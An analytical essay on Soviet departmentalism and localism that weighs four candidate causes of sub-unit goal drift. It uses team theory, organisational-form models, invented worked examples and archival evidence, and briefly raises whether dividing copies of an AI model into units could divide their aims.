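# Departmentalism and localism in the Soviet economy, and whether dividing an organisation divides its aims

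## Ministries, regions and the charge that they served themselves

For decades, Soviet leaders accused their own officials of two faults, departmentalism and localism. Departmentalism (*vedomstvennost*, from *vedomstvo*, a government department) meant that a ministry pursued its own branch's interest at the expense of the whole economy. The usual complaint was that a ministry built small factories of its own for parts that a specialised plant elsewhere could make more cheaply. Localism (*mestnichestvo*) meant that a region pursued its own interest at the economy's expense, usually by keeping for local use what planners had assigned elsewhere. Both are examples of sub-unit goal drift, in which the people in one part of an organisation come to put that part above the purpose it exists to serve.

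From the fifteenth to the seventeenth century, *mestnichestvo* was the Muscovite system of noble precedence. A nobleman's claim to a post depended on his seniority within his family and on his family's standing against others, as shown in records of past appointments. *Mesto* means "place", which for the nobles meant rank, and they fought over it down to the seating at the tsar's table. Soviet officials used *mestnichestvo* to mean localism, with "place" meaning locality.

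The Soviet state owned industry and for most of the period ran it by branch. A ministry in Moscow managed one branch, such as coal or electrical products, and its enterprises throughout the country. Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the national plan and reconciled the ministries' claims on one another's products. Gregory's encyclopedia entry *Ministries, Economic* describes ministers as answerable to both the Council of Ministers (the government) and the Communist Party's Central Committee, which counted for more in the long run. Inside each ministry, main administrations called *glavki* did most of the operational work and supervised the enterprises. A few senior party leaders ranked above the ministers, and each oversaw a group of ministries. The economist Alec Nove called these leaders "overlords", a term that Crowfoot and Harrison (1990) adopt in *The USSR Council of Ministers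 Under Late Stalinism, 1945-1954*.

The party had its own regional organisation alongside the ministries. Russia, the largest of the fifteen republics, had about eighty regions, and the most powerful official in each was the first secretary of the regional party, to whom even the head of the regional government was subordinate. According to Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *M-form hierarchy with poorly-diversified divisions*, first secretaries were always responsible for their region's agriculture but were responsible for its industry only between 1957 and 1965. These were their formal responsibilities, and practice could differ. Khlevniuk (2018), in *Decentralizing Dictatorship*, found from archival research that during the Second World War local authorities in some regions ran the economy as a single complex and moved workers, equipment and materials between enterprises that reported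 to different ministries.

### One order for steel castings

An order for steel castings (parts made by pouring molten steel into moulds) illustrates how much a factory depended on people outside its ministry. The order and its figures are invented, but the steps follow Gregory's description.

A tractor plant needs 1,000 tons of castings for next year's tractors and has no foundry. Its director sends a request to his *glavk*, where officials add it to the requests of the other tractor plants. The minister's staff then bargain with Gosplan over how many tractors the ministry will produce and how much metal, machinery and other supplies it may draw. Everyone above the director relies on him for the facts about what his plant can do, and he has reason to withhold some of them, because a low target and ample supplies make his year easier.

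Castings of this kind would probably count as a "funded" commodity, one that Gosplan and Gossnab, the state committee for supply, allocated centrally. They gave each ministry a quota, and the ministry, as "fund holder", divided it among its own enterprises. Suppose the tractor plant is allotted 900 tons, due from a foundry that belongs to the ministry of ferrous metallurgy.

From here on the tractor plant needs the help of people with a different boss. The foundry's director has his own output target. If a furnace fails in the spring, his ministry can petition Gosplan for a *korrektirovka*, a "correction" of the plan, which normally meant a lower target. Party officials condemned the practice, but ministries used it constantly. Formally the Council of Ministers ruled on these petitions, though Gosplan usually made the decision. Suppose Gosplan cuts the foundry's target by a tenth, from 900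 tons to 810. The foundry ships 810 tons and has fulfilled its plan, but the tractor plant is 90 tons short, and its own target stands unless its ministry also wins a correction.

The tractor plant's director cannot legally make up the difference by trading with another factory, because the law forbade enterprises to exchange funded goods, though they did so anyway. He can complain to his *glavk*, whose chief can complain to the minister, who can take the matter to Gosplan or to an overlord. Gosplan or the overlord can then press the other minister, who can pass the demand down to the foundry. Nobody below them has authority over both plants. The remaining remedy is for the tractor ministry to build its own foundry. Gregory lists this sort of integration among the standard responses of ministries under pressure to meet their plans, along with bargaining for lower targets and demanding extra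 inputs.

When a regional council runs the foundry instead of a ministry, as happened between 1957 and 1965, it may also run the tractor plant if the two are close together. If they are in different regions, the order crosses a regional border instead of a ministerial one. Localism could then disrupt the order, because the regional officials who control the foundry may want its castings for their own building sites.

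### Ministries, then regions, then ministries

The branch system took shape in stages, and its boundaries changed often. In the 1920s one body, the Supreme Council of the National Economy, regulated all state industry. By the end of the first five-year plan in 1932, three people's commissariats (as ministries were called until 1946) had replaced it, one each for heavy industry, light industry and timber. The commissariat of heavy industry had broken up into at least 17 smaller ones by 1941. Crowfoot and Harrison count two complete cycles of splitting and merging within a postwar decade, and the beginning of a third.

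They explain the cycle mainly by a dilemma, though they also allow for leadership struggles, in which breaking up a ministry could weaken its chief. The head of a very large ministry was too remote from his enterprises to notice idle capacity or hoarded materials, so leaders split ministries to bring supervisors closer to the shop floor. But every split turned some deliveries within a ministry into deliveries between ministries. Gosplan then had more parties to reconcile, and each ministry's attempt to supply itself did more damage, because a narrow ministry that makes its own castings, bricks and tools strays further from what it does well than a broad one. So leaders merged them again. In the example, one merger would put the tractor plant and the foundry under the same minister, but he would know less about each.

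In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the party's leader, replaced ministries with regional bodies. A CIA study written that year relays an account of the December 1956 Central Committee meeting. The account came through an intermediary from a Soviet source the agency thought reliable. According to this account, speakers harshly criticised "departmentalism", meaning barriers between ministries that made it harder for plants to specialise and cooperate. They blamed it for duplicate production, wasted investment and freight that crossed the country in both directions. Leaders considered another merger of related ministries but rejected it.

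Public complaints that winter and spring gave specific examples. A speaker from Moscow told the Supreme Soviet, the legislature, that the Ministry of the Chemical Industry had spent seven years and over 100 million rubles on a plastics factory that was still unfinished. Nobody now seemed to need it, because a similar plant nearby, under another ministry, had plenty of spare capacity. A Ukrainian speaker described the enlargement of the Odessa waterworks, which the government had ordered in 1951 and again in 1952. It was only half done in 1957 because many of the "interested ministries" that were to share the cost had not built their part. Khrushchev cited a street in Sverdlovsk, Time magazine reported, where building organisations from seven ministries and departments were assigned to build eight apartment houses.

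Politicians reported these cases when the leadership wanted to hear such things, and the cases differ more than the single label "departmentalism" suggests. The plastics factory was a case of duplication, and the Odessa waterworks was a case of neglecting a shared task. In Sverdlovsk seven builders did what one could have done, with no sign that any of them was seeking an advantage. None of the reports gives an official's reasons, and historians still dispute whether departmentalism was a practice or chiefly an accusation. Koleva and Kolev (2025), in *"Departmental approach" in the economic development of the Northern districts of Tyumen Region*, hold that in the gas-producing areas of western Siberia it was mainly a "figure of speech".

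The law of 10 May 1957, which Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Reform of Economic Administration* (1957) reproduces in English, abolished 25 ministries and transferred their enterprises to regional economic councils, the *sovnarkhozy* (singular *sovnarkhoz*). The government created 105 of these councils, 68 of them in Russia. According to the law, a handful of ministries in Moscow could no longer manage more than 200,000 industrial enterprises and 100,000 construction projects "concretely and efficiently", and management by territory would remove "numerous departmental barriers". Ministries for aviation, defence, shipbuilding and a few other branches remained to plan their industries and maintain technical standards, though the law provided for transferring certain listed plants from these ministries to the councils as well.

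Central officials soon accused the councils of localism. Khrushchev began merging them into larger ones in 1962 and lost power in October 1964. His successor, Leonid Brezhnev, brought back the branch ministries in September 1965. Kochneva (2008), in *A ministry as a department of the soviet economic government in 1965-1970*, notes that the restored ministries bore full responsibility for their industries' results. They ran Soviet industry until the state ended in 1991, though they were reorganised many times, including a move to "super-ministries" after 1985.

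### Four candidate causes

Four explanations might account for why officials of a single state, under a single party and a single plan, behaved like this. Several can be true at once, but they are worth distinguishing because they lead to different predictions.

Perhaps dividing tasks and information is enough to divide aims. The tractor ministry's staff hear every day about idle assembly lines and almost never about the foundry's furnaces. Officials who sincerely wanted the best for the whole economy could still overrate their own part of it, because they know it best and because their superiors told them to look after it. If so, even people who lose nothing by putting the whole first should drift toward favouring their own part.

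A second possibility is own-unit rewards, meaning promotion, punishment or scoring that depends on the unit's own results rather than those of the whole. In the example, the foundry's minister gets credit for fulfilling the plan, and nobody holds him responsible for the missing tractors. Gregory traces the ministries' bargaining and their desire for integration to constant pressure to meet their targets. On this view, the remedy is to change what officials are held responsible for, even if the boundaries between ministries stay the same. This may not be easy. Crowfoot and Harrison note that Soviet leaders widely used bonuses for managers after 1930, and that in an economy of permanent shortage these either had little effect or taught managers to protect their incomes with less effort.

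Unreliable supply is another explanation. Crowfoot and Harrison argue that both enterprises and ministries preferred inputs from within their own organisations because they could not be sure what planners would allot them. They note that this sent orders to small auxiliary workshops instead of specialised, low-cost producers. An invented example shows why a sensible manager might still choose the workshop. Suppose castings cost 100 rubles a ton from the specialised foundry and 150 from a workshop at the tractor plant, and each missing ton costs 1,000 rubles in lost tractors. If one ton in ten never arrives from the foundry and the plant pays only for what it receives, each ton ordered costs on average 90 rubles in payments and 100 in losses, or 190 in all. The workshop, if it never fails, costs 150.

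A director who cared only about national output might build the same workshop. The country would do better to spend those 150 rubles at the specialised foundry, which would make 1.5 tons with them, or 1.35 after the same rate of failure, but the director of a tractor plant has no power to do that. So an in-house foundry alone is not evidence that anyone's aims had drifted, because it might equally be a loyal official's best choice with the powers he had. If unreliable supply is the main cause, in-house production should shrink when deliveries become dependable, even if officials' motives stay the same.

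Finally, officials may have been pursuing private interests, which here include careers, comforts, patronage and loyalty to their home region. Crowfoot and Harrison describe managers and employees who diverted enterprise resources to their own leisure and consumption. They suspect that splitting ministries also bred slack at the top, because it multiplied senior posts and made them harder to supervise. Careers also figure under own-unit rewards, so the source of the motive matters. If the centre promotes a first secretary because his region's output grew, his motive comes from the design of the system, whereas he would want posts for his friends or a new theatre for his city whatever post he held.

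The four also reinforce one another, which makes the historical record hard to interpret. When one ministry hoards metal, for whatever reason, it makes supply less reliable for all the others and so gives them a legitimate reason to hoard.

### Two meanings of "structure alone"

The claim that structure alone sets the parts of an organisation against each other can mean two things. In the narrow sense, agents who all want the same thing come into conflict only because tasks and information are divided among them, and because of any uncertainty about deliveries that follows. In the broad sense, structure also includes the rewards that the design attaches to each unit. A minister judged on tractors will fight for tractors even if he is not greedy and his view of the country has not narrowed. Neither sense includes the private interests that officials bring with them.

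The broad claim is much easier to believe, and Soviet history bears mostly on it. No Soviet ministry was a structure in the narrow sense, because the men who ran it always had something to gain or lose by its results. The 1957 reform did not separate structure from incentives either, since Khrushchev moved the borders and changed the rewards together. Markevich and Zhuravskaya report that he toured the country telling regional leaders that vigorous leadership would earn promotion. The regions' misbehaviour after 1957 therefore does not by itself show whether the new borders or the new rewards were responsible. Evidence on the narrow claim has to come from settings where people divide the work and nobody gains by favouring his own part.

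The question of whether dividing an organisation divides its aims now also arises for artificial intelligence. A developer can run many copies of one model and sort them into units with separate tasks. The copies share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model responds), but each has its own instructions and context. If division alone can split aims, copies that start with one goal could still end up working against each other. If aims drift apart only when units are rewarded for their own results or their members have private interests, much depends on how developers train and score the copies.

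## What economic theory says about when divided organisations pursue divided aims

Economists use team theory to study the narrow case in which everyone in an organisation wants the same thing. Marschak and Radner (1958) set out an early version in *Economic Theory of Teams*. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defined a team as a number of decision-makers with "common interests and beliefs" who control different decisions and may act on different information. The theorist works out how to share the decisions and information among the members, and what rule each member should follow given what he will know.

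One of these models is much like Soviet planning. *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams* (Arrow and Radner, 1979) describes a resource manager who divides resources among many production processes. Each process has its own manager, and its output depends on the resources it receives, a decision its manager makes locally, and a random condition. In one of the two patterns of communication the paper compares, the resource manager has full information when he allots resources, while each process manager knows only his local conditions. Gosplan would be the resource manager and the ministries the process managers. The big differences are that Gosplan never had full information and that everyone in the model wants the same result.

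In Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, members can make mistakes because they act on partial knowledge, but they never work against one another. The economist Theodore Groves pointed out that the standard team problem involves no incentive problem because there is no conflict of interest. Marschak and Radner assumed a common goal to study how well people who share one could do, so their theory cannot be used to determine whether dividing the work divides people's aims. Historians can use it as a baseline for judging whether real Soviet ministers behaved differently from perfectly loyal ones. Even perfectly loyal ministers would do several of the things that Soviet leaders condemned as departmentalism.

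### The castings order with loyal ministers

A simplified version of the castings problem, with invented figures, shows this. A ministry makes a machine worth 300 to the country if the castings arrive and nothing if they do not. The minister can order the castings from another ministry's foundry for 100, or build his own foundry, which never fails, for 150. If he orders them, they arrive with probability *p*, and he pays whether or not they do.

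A loyal minister compares what each choice is worth to the country. His own foundry gives 300 − 150 = 150 for certain. Ordering from a specialised foundry gives 300*p* − 100 on average, where *p* is the probability that it delivers. The two are equal when *p* is 250/300, or about 0.83, so he builds his own if the specialised foundry fails more than one time in six, even though ordering costs only two-thirds as much.

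Dividing the information makes the machine minister's conduct look worse without making him less loyal. Suppose the other ministry's furnace is sound half the time (*p* = 0.95) and worn the other half (*p* = 0.65), and only the foundry's staff know which. The minister knows only the average, 0.80, so he builds every time and gets 150. If the staff told him, he would order when the furnace was sound, getting 185, and build when it was worn, getting 150, for an average of 167.5. The message is therefore worth 17.5 per machine, and a well-designed team sends it only if it costs less than that. If the team does without it, an inspector will find half the time that the minister built a foundry although a cheaper one was in good order.

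Now suppose there is also an own-unit reward, so that the chief of the ministry is reprimanded or loses his post when he misses his plan, and he weighs this as a further loss of 300. Ordering is then worth 300*p* − 100 − 300(1 − *p*) = 600*p* − 400 to him. He builds when this is less than 150, or when *p* is below 550/600, about 0.92.

| Chance that the castings arrive | Ordering: worth to the country | Ordering: worth to a chief who fears a missed plan | Own foundry: worth to either |
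|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 140 | 80 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 170 | 140 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 185 | 170 | 150 |

When the chance of delivery is 0.80, the loyal minister and the frightened minister both build, and at 0.95 both order. They choose differently only between 0.83 and 0.92, as in the middle row, where the frightened minister builds and the country loses 20. Duplication is evidence of conflicting aims only in that range. The range widens as the penalty for missing the plan rises. If the frightened minister weighs a missed plan at 3,000, he builds whenever the chance of delivery is below about 0.985. If his superiors count his output but ignore his costs, he builds unless delivery is certain.

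The conflict is clearer on the supplier's side of the order. Suppose the foundry's minister could raise *p* from 0.85 to 0.95 by spending 20 on his furnaces. The better odds are worth 30 to the country, a tenth of the machine's value, so a loyal minister would spend the money, but one whose own record does not suffer when castings fail to arrive would keep it. Late castings are a spillover, an effect of one unit's action on another unit's results, and a minister rewarded only for his own unit's results has no reason to care about them.

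So far *p* has been fixed, but the reliability of supply depended partly on what the ministries themselves did. Suppose many ministries face the same choice, and *p* is 0.95 when they all order and 0.80 when they all build, perhaps because the small foundries draw off metal and skilled moulders that the large ones need. When everyone orders, each loyal minister finds ordering worth 185 and building worth 150, so he goes on ordering. When everyone builds, ordering is worth only 140, so he goes on building. The country would gain 35 per machine if they all switched from building to ordering, but even if every minister knows this, none can bring it about alone. Team theorists call such a state person-by-person optimal, meaning that no member can improve the common result by changing only his own decision.

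The number of ministers who would have to switch together depends on their motives. If *p* rises linearly with the share who order, a loyal minister orders once about a ninth of them do, because he also counts the benefit to others who depend on the big foundries. A minister who considers only his own machine waits until just over a fifth order, and a chief who fears missing the plan waits until nearly four-fifths do. Loyal ministers can end up in the bad state even without the penalty for a missed plan, but the penalty makes that state much harder to leave.

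A historian who finds an in-house foundry in the archives cannot tell whether the ministry was pursuing its own aims or the state's without knowing how often outside deliveries arrived, what happened to chiefs who missed their plans, and what the minister believed at the time. A loyal minister may build a foundry because he thinks *p*, the chance that an outside delivery arrives, is 0.75 when it is really 0.90. He and the foundry's staff would then no longer share beliefs, so they would not be a team in Radner's sense, even though nobody's stated goal had changed. The economic models take beliefs as given, so whether belonging to a unit distorts people's judgement in this way has to be tested by psychological experiments.

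### Organising by branch or by region

In the castings example, the borders between ministries are fixed. Other economists have asked where the borders should go, comparing two designs from the history of American companies. Before the Second World War the Ford Motor Company was a U-form (unitary form), with departments for production, sales and purchasing, each useless without the others. General Motors was an M-form (multidivisional form), with divisions such as Chevrolet and Pontiac that each made and sold their own cars. Maskin, Qian and Xu (2000), in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form*, describe the Soviet economy as a "gigantic U-form" of about sixty specialised ministries, and the Chinese economy since 1958 as closer to an M-form, with regions as its divisions.

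The U-form can have problems even when everyone is loyal. Qian, Roland and Xu (2006), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, assume there is no incentive problem and treat the organisation as a team. Their example is a firm that makes two models of truck, each of which needs an engine and a body. The engine must fit the body, or the truck will not run. Sharing parts between the two models would be useful, but the trucks can run without shared parts.

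In the U-form, one manager handles the engines for both truck models and another handles the bodies. Each can easily see how to share parts between models, but neither can fit an engine to a body, so they report to the top manager, who does the fitting. Each report reaches him correctly with a probability that Qian and colleagues call λ. He needs a correct report from both managers, so the fitting succeeds with probability λ². In the M-form, each manager handles the engine and body of one model. Each fits his own truck without error, but they do the fitting work twice and lose some of the benefit of shared parts.

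If each specialised unit's report has a chance λ of arriving correctly, the chance of success is λ multiplied by itself once for each unit, so it falls as units are added. Qian and colleagues count at least seven ministries that had to take part in any change to Soviet grain production. If each ministry's report had a 0.9 chance of arriving correctly (an invented figure), all seven would be right only 48 percent of the time. Qian and colleagues also cite estimates that Gosplan handled about 12 million planning indicators, while its Chinese counterpart never had more than 1,000, since Chinese regional governments did most of the coordinating themselves. So a joint project such as the Odessa waterworks could stall even if nobody was seeking an advantage, although in that case neglect of a shared task is at least as likely.

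Qian and colleagues also model how organisations try out new ideas. An M-form organisation can try a risky idea in one division and extend it if it works. In their model, a U-form organisation always does better to change everything at once than to start with one unit. If it changed the engines first, for example, it would have to fit them to the old bodies and later fit everything again. The M-form therefore does better when an idea will probably fail, but the U-form does better when the idea will probably succeed, because it avoids duplicated work.

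They cite farming and steel as evidence. Chinese household farming began in a couple of counties in Anhui and Sichuan in the late 1970s and spread from about 14 percent of rural households in 1980 to more than 98 percent in 1984. The Soviet leadership, by contrast, launched its land-leasing reform nationwide in 1989. In steel, where improvements were more predictable, Soviet output rose from 14.5 million tons in 1947 to 102 million in 1967. Chinese output in 1969 was similar to the Soviet level of 1947, but it reached only 61.6 million tons in 1989.

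The farming comparison fits the model, but it covers only one pair of countries, and their politics were very different. The steel comparison is weaker because Soviet mills in 1947 were still recovering from the war, which makes rapid growth easier. Regional councils also ran most Soviet industry for about eight of the twenty years meant to show what ministries could do.

### Why comparing unit heads can raise effort

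Maskin, Qian and Xu drop the assumption that everyone shares a goal. Managers in their model dislike effort, and the centre cannot see how hard they work, so it can reward them only according to output. The model has two regions and two industries, with one plant for each combination. Output depends on effort and luck. A flood might hit one region, or locusts might hit agriculture in both. A good regional manager reinforces the river banks beforehand, and a good head of agriculture stocks crop sprays.

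The centre struggles to tell a lazy manager from an unlucky one. It can do so more easily by comparing managers, which economists call relative performance evaluation or yardstick competition. If output falls by 1 percent in one region and by 3 percent in a similar region during the same drought, the drought explains little of the gap, and the centre can reward the better manager with some confidence. But if steel output rises by 8 percent and coal output by 2 percent, the gap may reflect only the state of the coal seams. When results show effort more clearly, the centre can tie rewards to effort more effectively, and managers work harder.

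Whether regions or ministries make the better yardstick depends on how similar their luck is. In the simplest case, where the two regions are alike and so are the two industries, the M-form gives incentives at least as good as the U-form exactly when

V(R) − C(R) ≤ V(I) − C(I).

Here V(R) is the variance of a region's luck, C(R) is the covariance between the luck of the two regions, and V(I) and C(I) are the same quantities for industries. Each side of the formula is half the variance of the difference between two units' luck, so the formula compares the noise left after subtracting one unit's result from the other's. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that regional luck has a variance of 9 and a covariance of 7, while industrial luck has a variance of 6 and a covariance of 1. The formula then gives 2 for regions and 5 for industries. Regions are the better yardstick, even though each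 region's luck varies more than each industry's, because the two regions' luck tends to vary together.

The choice of form affects only the middle managers (ministers or regional heads). The centre has the same information about the managers at the top and at the bottom under either form.

To see whether regions are easier to compare, Maskin and colleagues used data on 520 Chinese state enterprises from 1986 to 1991. They made 63 comparisons between provinces and hypothetical ministries. Provinces gave less noise on both measures in 44 of them and more noise on both in none. Six years of data were too few for a formal test. Regions may well not have been easier to compare in the Soviet Union, where they specialised much more. Maskin and colleagues set aside the case in which all the plants of an industry lie in one region, because organising by region would then be the same as organising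 by industry, but they noted that some Soviet industries were close to this case.

### Why comparing unit heads can reward harm

A manager in that model can work or slack, and his effort affects output only in the plants under him. Markevich and Zhuravskaya say the benefits depend on this condition. They argue that if one division's policies affect another's results, division heads who compete for promotion have reason to pursue policies that hurt their neighbours, because a weak neighbour makes their own division look better.

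Judging an official on his own unit's results makes him indifferent to his neighbour's losses, while judging him against his neighbour can make him gain from them. Suppose a regional chief can withhold a shipment of castings that his own region cannot use. If he does, his region loses 1, the payment for the shipment, and his neighbour loses 4. He ships if Moscow judges him on national output, which would fall by 5 if he withheld, and also if it judges him on his own region's output, which would fall by 1. He withholds if Moscow judges him on the difference between his region and his neighbour's, because withholding puts him 3 ahead. If his own builders could use the castings, so that keeping them brought his region a gain of 1, a reward for regional output would be enough to make him keep them.

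The temptation to sabotage a neighbour weakens as the number of rivals grows. If Moscow compared each of Russia's eighty or so regions with the average of the rest, taking 4 from one neighbour would lower that average by only about 0.05, so a chief who gave up 1 to do so would end up worse off. Sabotage is worthwhile when Moscow compares neighbours directly, when the victim is a close rival for the same promotion, or when one action hurts many regions at once. This suggests that most localism needed no malice, since a chief rewarded only for the region's own results already gains by keeping resources that the region can use.

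Economists who study pay inside firms have found the same problem. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying workers by rank can be as efficient as paying them by output if the workers are indifferent to risk. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that when pay depends on comparison and workers can damage the firm by being uncooperative, narrowing the gaps in pay reduces such behaviour, so some narrowing is efficient. *Sabotage in Tournaments* reports a laboratory experiment that supports this. Participants put in more effort when the gap between prizes was wider, but they also sabotaged each other more. They did so less when the experimenters called it "sabotage". The participants were individuals in a laboratory, not heads of regions, but Moscow would face the same trade-off if it promoted regional chiefs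 by comparing them.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya cite Cai and Treisman (2004), *State corroding federalism*, in support of the point about harmful competition, but that paper describes a different mechanism. Cai and Treisman consider a centre whose power to enforce rules depends on the regions themselves. Regional governments that compete for capital may shield firms from central tax collectors, bankruptcy courts and regulators. This weakens central enforcement, usually leaving everyone worse off, and the centre can no longer rely on the rules and transfers that, in the usual defence of regional competition, correct its side effects. Soviet regions did not compete for private capital, so the argument only partly applies to them, but regional officials who covered up for local factories would have weakened Moscow in a similar way.

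Ministries also harmed one another. Markevich and Zhuravskaya presume, without measuring this, that these effects were smaller than those between regions, because the ministries were already largely self-sufficient. If they are right, in-house supply had a benefit that its critics overlooked, because a minister with his own foundry cannot suffer from another minister's missed deliveries. When chiefs are rewarded for their own unit's results, conflict therefore depends heavily on which plants need each other and whether a border separates them. A region that contains both the foundry and the tractor plant has one chief who gains from the tractors and pays for the furnaces, but a region that contains only foundries is in much the same position as a ministry of foundries.

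### What should happen when regions replace ministries

All four possible explanations predict some form of localism after 1957, but they differ on how quickly it would appear, which regions would show it most, and what officials would do with the resources they kept.

If the division affected only tasks and information, and aims stayed common, plants within one region would coordinate better and plants in different regions worse, but the mistakes would have no particular direction. Officials who did not know their neighbours' needs would sometimes ship castings they should have kept. A consistent bias towards the home region would mean that the division had also changed what officials wanted or believed. Such a change would probably come slowly, since outlooks form with experience, and men who had spent twenty years in a coal ministry might go on favouring coal for some time. The change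 should also appear whether or not promotion depended on the region's results.

If officials are rewarded for their own unit's results, their conduct should change as soon as they understand the new rules, and they should pursue whatever their superiors measure. If that is industrial growth in the region, regional chiefs will look after their own factories and let deliveries to other regions slip. If Moscow also compares regions, those with a wide mix of industries should do better than specialised ones, because their chiefs can raise output without depending much on neighbours. Markevich and Zhuravskaya tested this prediction on regional growth figures. When the ministries returned in 1965, the regional pattern should have faded and ministers should have gone back to favouring their branches.

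If unreliable supply causes duplication, the location of the supplier matters more than the official's career. A tractor plant should need its own workshop less if its foundry now answers to the same council, and more if the foundry lies across a regional border. The reform could even increase duplication without changing anyone's motives. In the castings example, if the upheaval cuts the chance of delivery from 0.90 to 0.80, a loyal minister or council chief stops ordering castings and starts building the capacity to make them. Duplication should also continue after the ministries return, for as long as deliveries keep failing.

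Private interests should follow control of resources, so transferring factories from ministers to regional officials would move the opportunities for patronage and comfort from Moscow to the provinces without necessarily reducing them. Evidence of such interests would be officials spending resources on offices, a stadium or jobs for friends even when this lowered the output on which Moscow judged them, because officials who cared only about their ratings would not do that. Central discipline should also matter. *Federalism with and without Political Centralization*, which compares China with post-Soviet Russia, attributes Russian local governments' obstruction of new firms partly to their capture by old firms and partly to officials' competition for illicit gains. It finds less of both in China, where the party could reward and punish local officials. Khrushchev's party had that power too,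 so officials should have diverted fewer resources to private ends wherever Moscow chose to punish them for it.

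## Ministries building their own supplies: archives and insiders' testimony

As the castings example showed, a loyal minister and a frightened one might both build a foundry. The Soviet record covers much more than foundries. Managers complained in newspapers, ministries reported on their own workshops, and army officers wrote to Moscow about the arms factories they inspected. Nearly all of these people wanted something from a superior, such as a lower target, more metal or somebody else's punishment, so their descriptions of what factories did are usually more trustworthy than their explanations of why.

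### Bargaining over the plan

Paul Gregory and Andrei Markevich, who worked on the archives of Stalin's commissariats, found that the commissariats and their *glavki* did most of the planning, although textbooks used to present Gosplan as the body that allocated Soviet resources. *Dysfunctions of Soviet economic ministries*, an essay on their research, describes how officials knew more about their factories than their superiors did, which helped them to win easy targets and to give misleading accounts when they missed them. The central offices had too few staff to check. The leaders responded with harsher punishments, which gave managers more reason to hide the truth and to make private deals with one another.

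Soviet managers had good reason to hold back, because a factory that did well could be given a harder target and then miss it. Tony Cliff, a Marxist who regarded the Soviet Union as a form of state capitalism, collected such cases from the Soviet press. His *Russia* quotes a construction newspaper of July 1955 on the Kornevskii Silicate Brick Plant. In 1954 the plant's staff cut the time that bricks spent in the autoclave, a pressurised steam chamber, to 9.8 hours, when the industry average was 12.4. The *glavki* usually based targets on what a factory had already achieved, and the plant's target for 1955 was 9.7 hours. The plant then had trouble getting raw materials and missed its plan for the first quarter. It now counted as a lagging factory, although it produced more per unit of equipment than other plants that had met their plans.

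Crowfoot and Harrison connect this habit of planning "from the achieved level" with the burden on Gosplan. Its staff spent so much time reconciling the ministries' everyday claims that they had little left to work out what each industry could or should produce, and last year's result was the easiest number to use. This could happen without hostile planners or selfish directors, but it rewarded concealment.

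Padded requests for supplies can arise in much the same way, because once planners expect padding, even a director who wants only what is best for the country has to pad. In an invented example, a factory needs 900 tons of metal, and planners cut every request by a tenth because they assume it is padded. The director has to ask for 1,000 tons to get 900. If the planners notice and start cutting by a fifth, he has to ask for 1,125, and an honest director who asks for 900 gets 720.

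Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with émigrés who had worked in Soviet industry, describes managers who gave themselves a "safety factor" by over-ordering materials and understating their factories' capacity. The émigrés tended to be biased against the system they had left. But they no longer needed anything from a minister, so they could admit to padding their own requests, which a serving manager writing to *Pravda*, the party newspaper, was very unlikely to do.

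Specialised contractors did most industrial building from 1936, and bank officials had to validate the records of finished work before releasing payment. Harrison and Simonov (2000), in *Voenpriemka*, note that client and contractor tended to collude in hiding breaches of contract, inflating costs and asking for more resources. The officials could audit only the paperwork, because they had no means of inspecting the site. Client and contractor usually belonged to different organisations, yet they cooperated well when both could gain at the state's expense.

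Some plans were impossible to meet in full. In 1956 *Pravda* reported that the separate items in the plan of an electrical equipment factory in Riga added up to 118 percent of the total output the same plan required. To make every item, the factory would have needed a third more workers than its plan allowed, and productivity would have had to rise by 39.9 percent instead of the planned 8.4. Even a loyal director had to ask for a correction or decide which customers to disappoint. If his superiors judged him on total output, he would probably choose those who had ordered the most troublesome items.

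### Bolts, spare parts and power stations

In 1939, one of the engineering ministries reported that its enterprises had made 98 percent of the replacement parts for their own machines. Cliff (1958), in *Changes in Stalinist Russia*, takes the figure from a Soviet economics journal of 1940. It covers only spare parts, and the ministry may have depended much more on outside suppliers for the components of its products. But it is better evidence than most because it comes from the ministry itself rather than from a rival's accusation.

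Another article in the same issue compared an American steel plant with a similar Soviet one. The American plant employed 298 maintenance workers and the Soviet plant 1,519, although the American plant produced 50% more. The Soviet plant therefore used between seven and eight times as many maintenance workers per ton. Cliff attributes this to self-sufficiency, because Soviet factories did work themselves that American ones could buy in. Some of the gap may have another cause, such as Soviet operators running their machines harder.

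Complaints about the cost became common in the 1950s. Glebovsky, the director of the Urals Engineering Works, said in 1955 that an angle-bar that would cost 20 kopeks from a specialised factory cost him 20 rubles. He said the war had forced every factory to make its own nuts, bolts and small components, and asked why he still had to. That year Nikolai Bulganin, the prime minister, told the party's Central Committee that a certain bolt cost 10 kopeks from a specialised plant and 1 ruble 40 kopeks from the workshop of the factory that used it.

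Soviet officials set prices with little regard to scarcity, so the ratios of 100 to 1 and 14 to 1 may be misleading. Bulganin also gave a physical measure, which is harder to distort. To make a ton of bolts, a specialised plant used 1,100 kilograms of metal and scrapped 100, while a small non-specialised workshop used 2,000 and scrapped 1,000.

According to Cliff, people accepted this waste because a minister, a *glavk* chief or a factory manager could give orders to his own workshop but could only ask another ministry's factory for help. In October 1940 the chief engineer of a Stalingrad tractor factory said that 753 tractors worth 18 million rubles stood in his yard, waiting for parts worth 100,000 rubles that the factory had to buy from others.

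Bulganin's figure and the engineer's together give a very rough estimate of when a workshop would have been worth its cost. Each ruble's worth of missing parts held up tractors worth 180 rubles. Suppose that the tractor factory could have made the parts itself for 14 times the price, as with the bolts, and that it paid for ordered parts whether or not they came. Making a ruble's worth of parts would then have cost 13 rubles more than ordering them. If the tractors had been lost for good, the workshop would have paid for itself whenever the chance that the parts wouldn't come was above 13/180, or about 7 percent. But the tractors were only late. If the delay cost the country a tenth of their value, or 18 rubles, the workshop would have been worthwhile only if deliveries failed more than 72 percent of the time.

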